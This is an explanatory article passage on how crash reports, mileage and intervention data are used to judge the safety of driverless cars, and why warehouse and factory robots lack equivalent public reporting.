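Shared software lets a company correct a fault in thousands of cars with one update, but a faulty update spreads just as fast. Operators can reduce this risk by giving new software to a few cars first, and by ensuring that a car can at least leave the traffic lane without the cloud or a remote worker. Warehouse robots that share software carry a similar risk. If Amazon's 500 robots running FAR-1 all have trouble with a certain kind of packaging, a new supplier that uses it could stop them all at once.

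### What made this evidence possible

NHTSA has required the crash reports since 2021. The rule covers any crash in which the automation was on within 30 seconds of the impact, so a company cannot avoid reporting a crash by switching the software off just before impact. NHTSA first required reports of nearly every contact. In June 2025 it raised the reporting threshold for minor damage, which brings the set of reported crashes closer to those people report to the police.

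But the rule does not require companies to report mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues counted 64 crashes of driverless cars run by Waymo and 41 of those run by Cruise, which has since stopped its service. They could not compare the two companies' crash rates per mile because only Waymo publishes enough mileage data. Baidu reports more than 240 million fully driverless kilometres, according to FintecDaily, but without a crash count, that distance cannot show how safe its cars are.

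The human benchmark existed long before driverless cars, because police forces record crashes and governments estimate how far people drive. Waymo's fleet has driven 271 million miles, enough for even uncommon events to be counted. Over 1 million miles, Waymo would expect fewer than one injury crash, too few to tell whether its cars were safer than human drivers.

Interventions are the most important measure for robots in warehouses and factories, but public data on them is scarce even for driverless cars. California requires companies to report when a car stops for two minutes or more and cannot proceed without help. Waymo treats these figures as confidential in its quarterly reports, but it made a one-time disclosure of 1,593 such stops.

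Warehouses and factories appear to have no equivalent of the federal crash reports. US employers must record serious work injuries, but a humanoid robot that drops a tote every hour without injuring anyone would not appear in those records. A human benchmark would be easier to obtain than on the road, because many warehouses already record how many items each worker handles. Amazon's researchers used such records to compare its Vulcan robot with people, but no rule required the company to publish the results.

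A comparable rule for robots would require operators to report hours worked, tasks completed and every stop that needed a person. Regulators have had less reason to demand this for robots than for vehicles on public roads, where a failure can hurt people who never agreed to take part. If a robot stops in a fenced area of a factory, the failure mostly affects the owner, who can record it without disclosing it.
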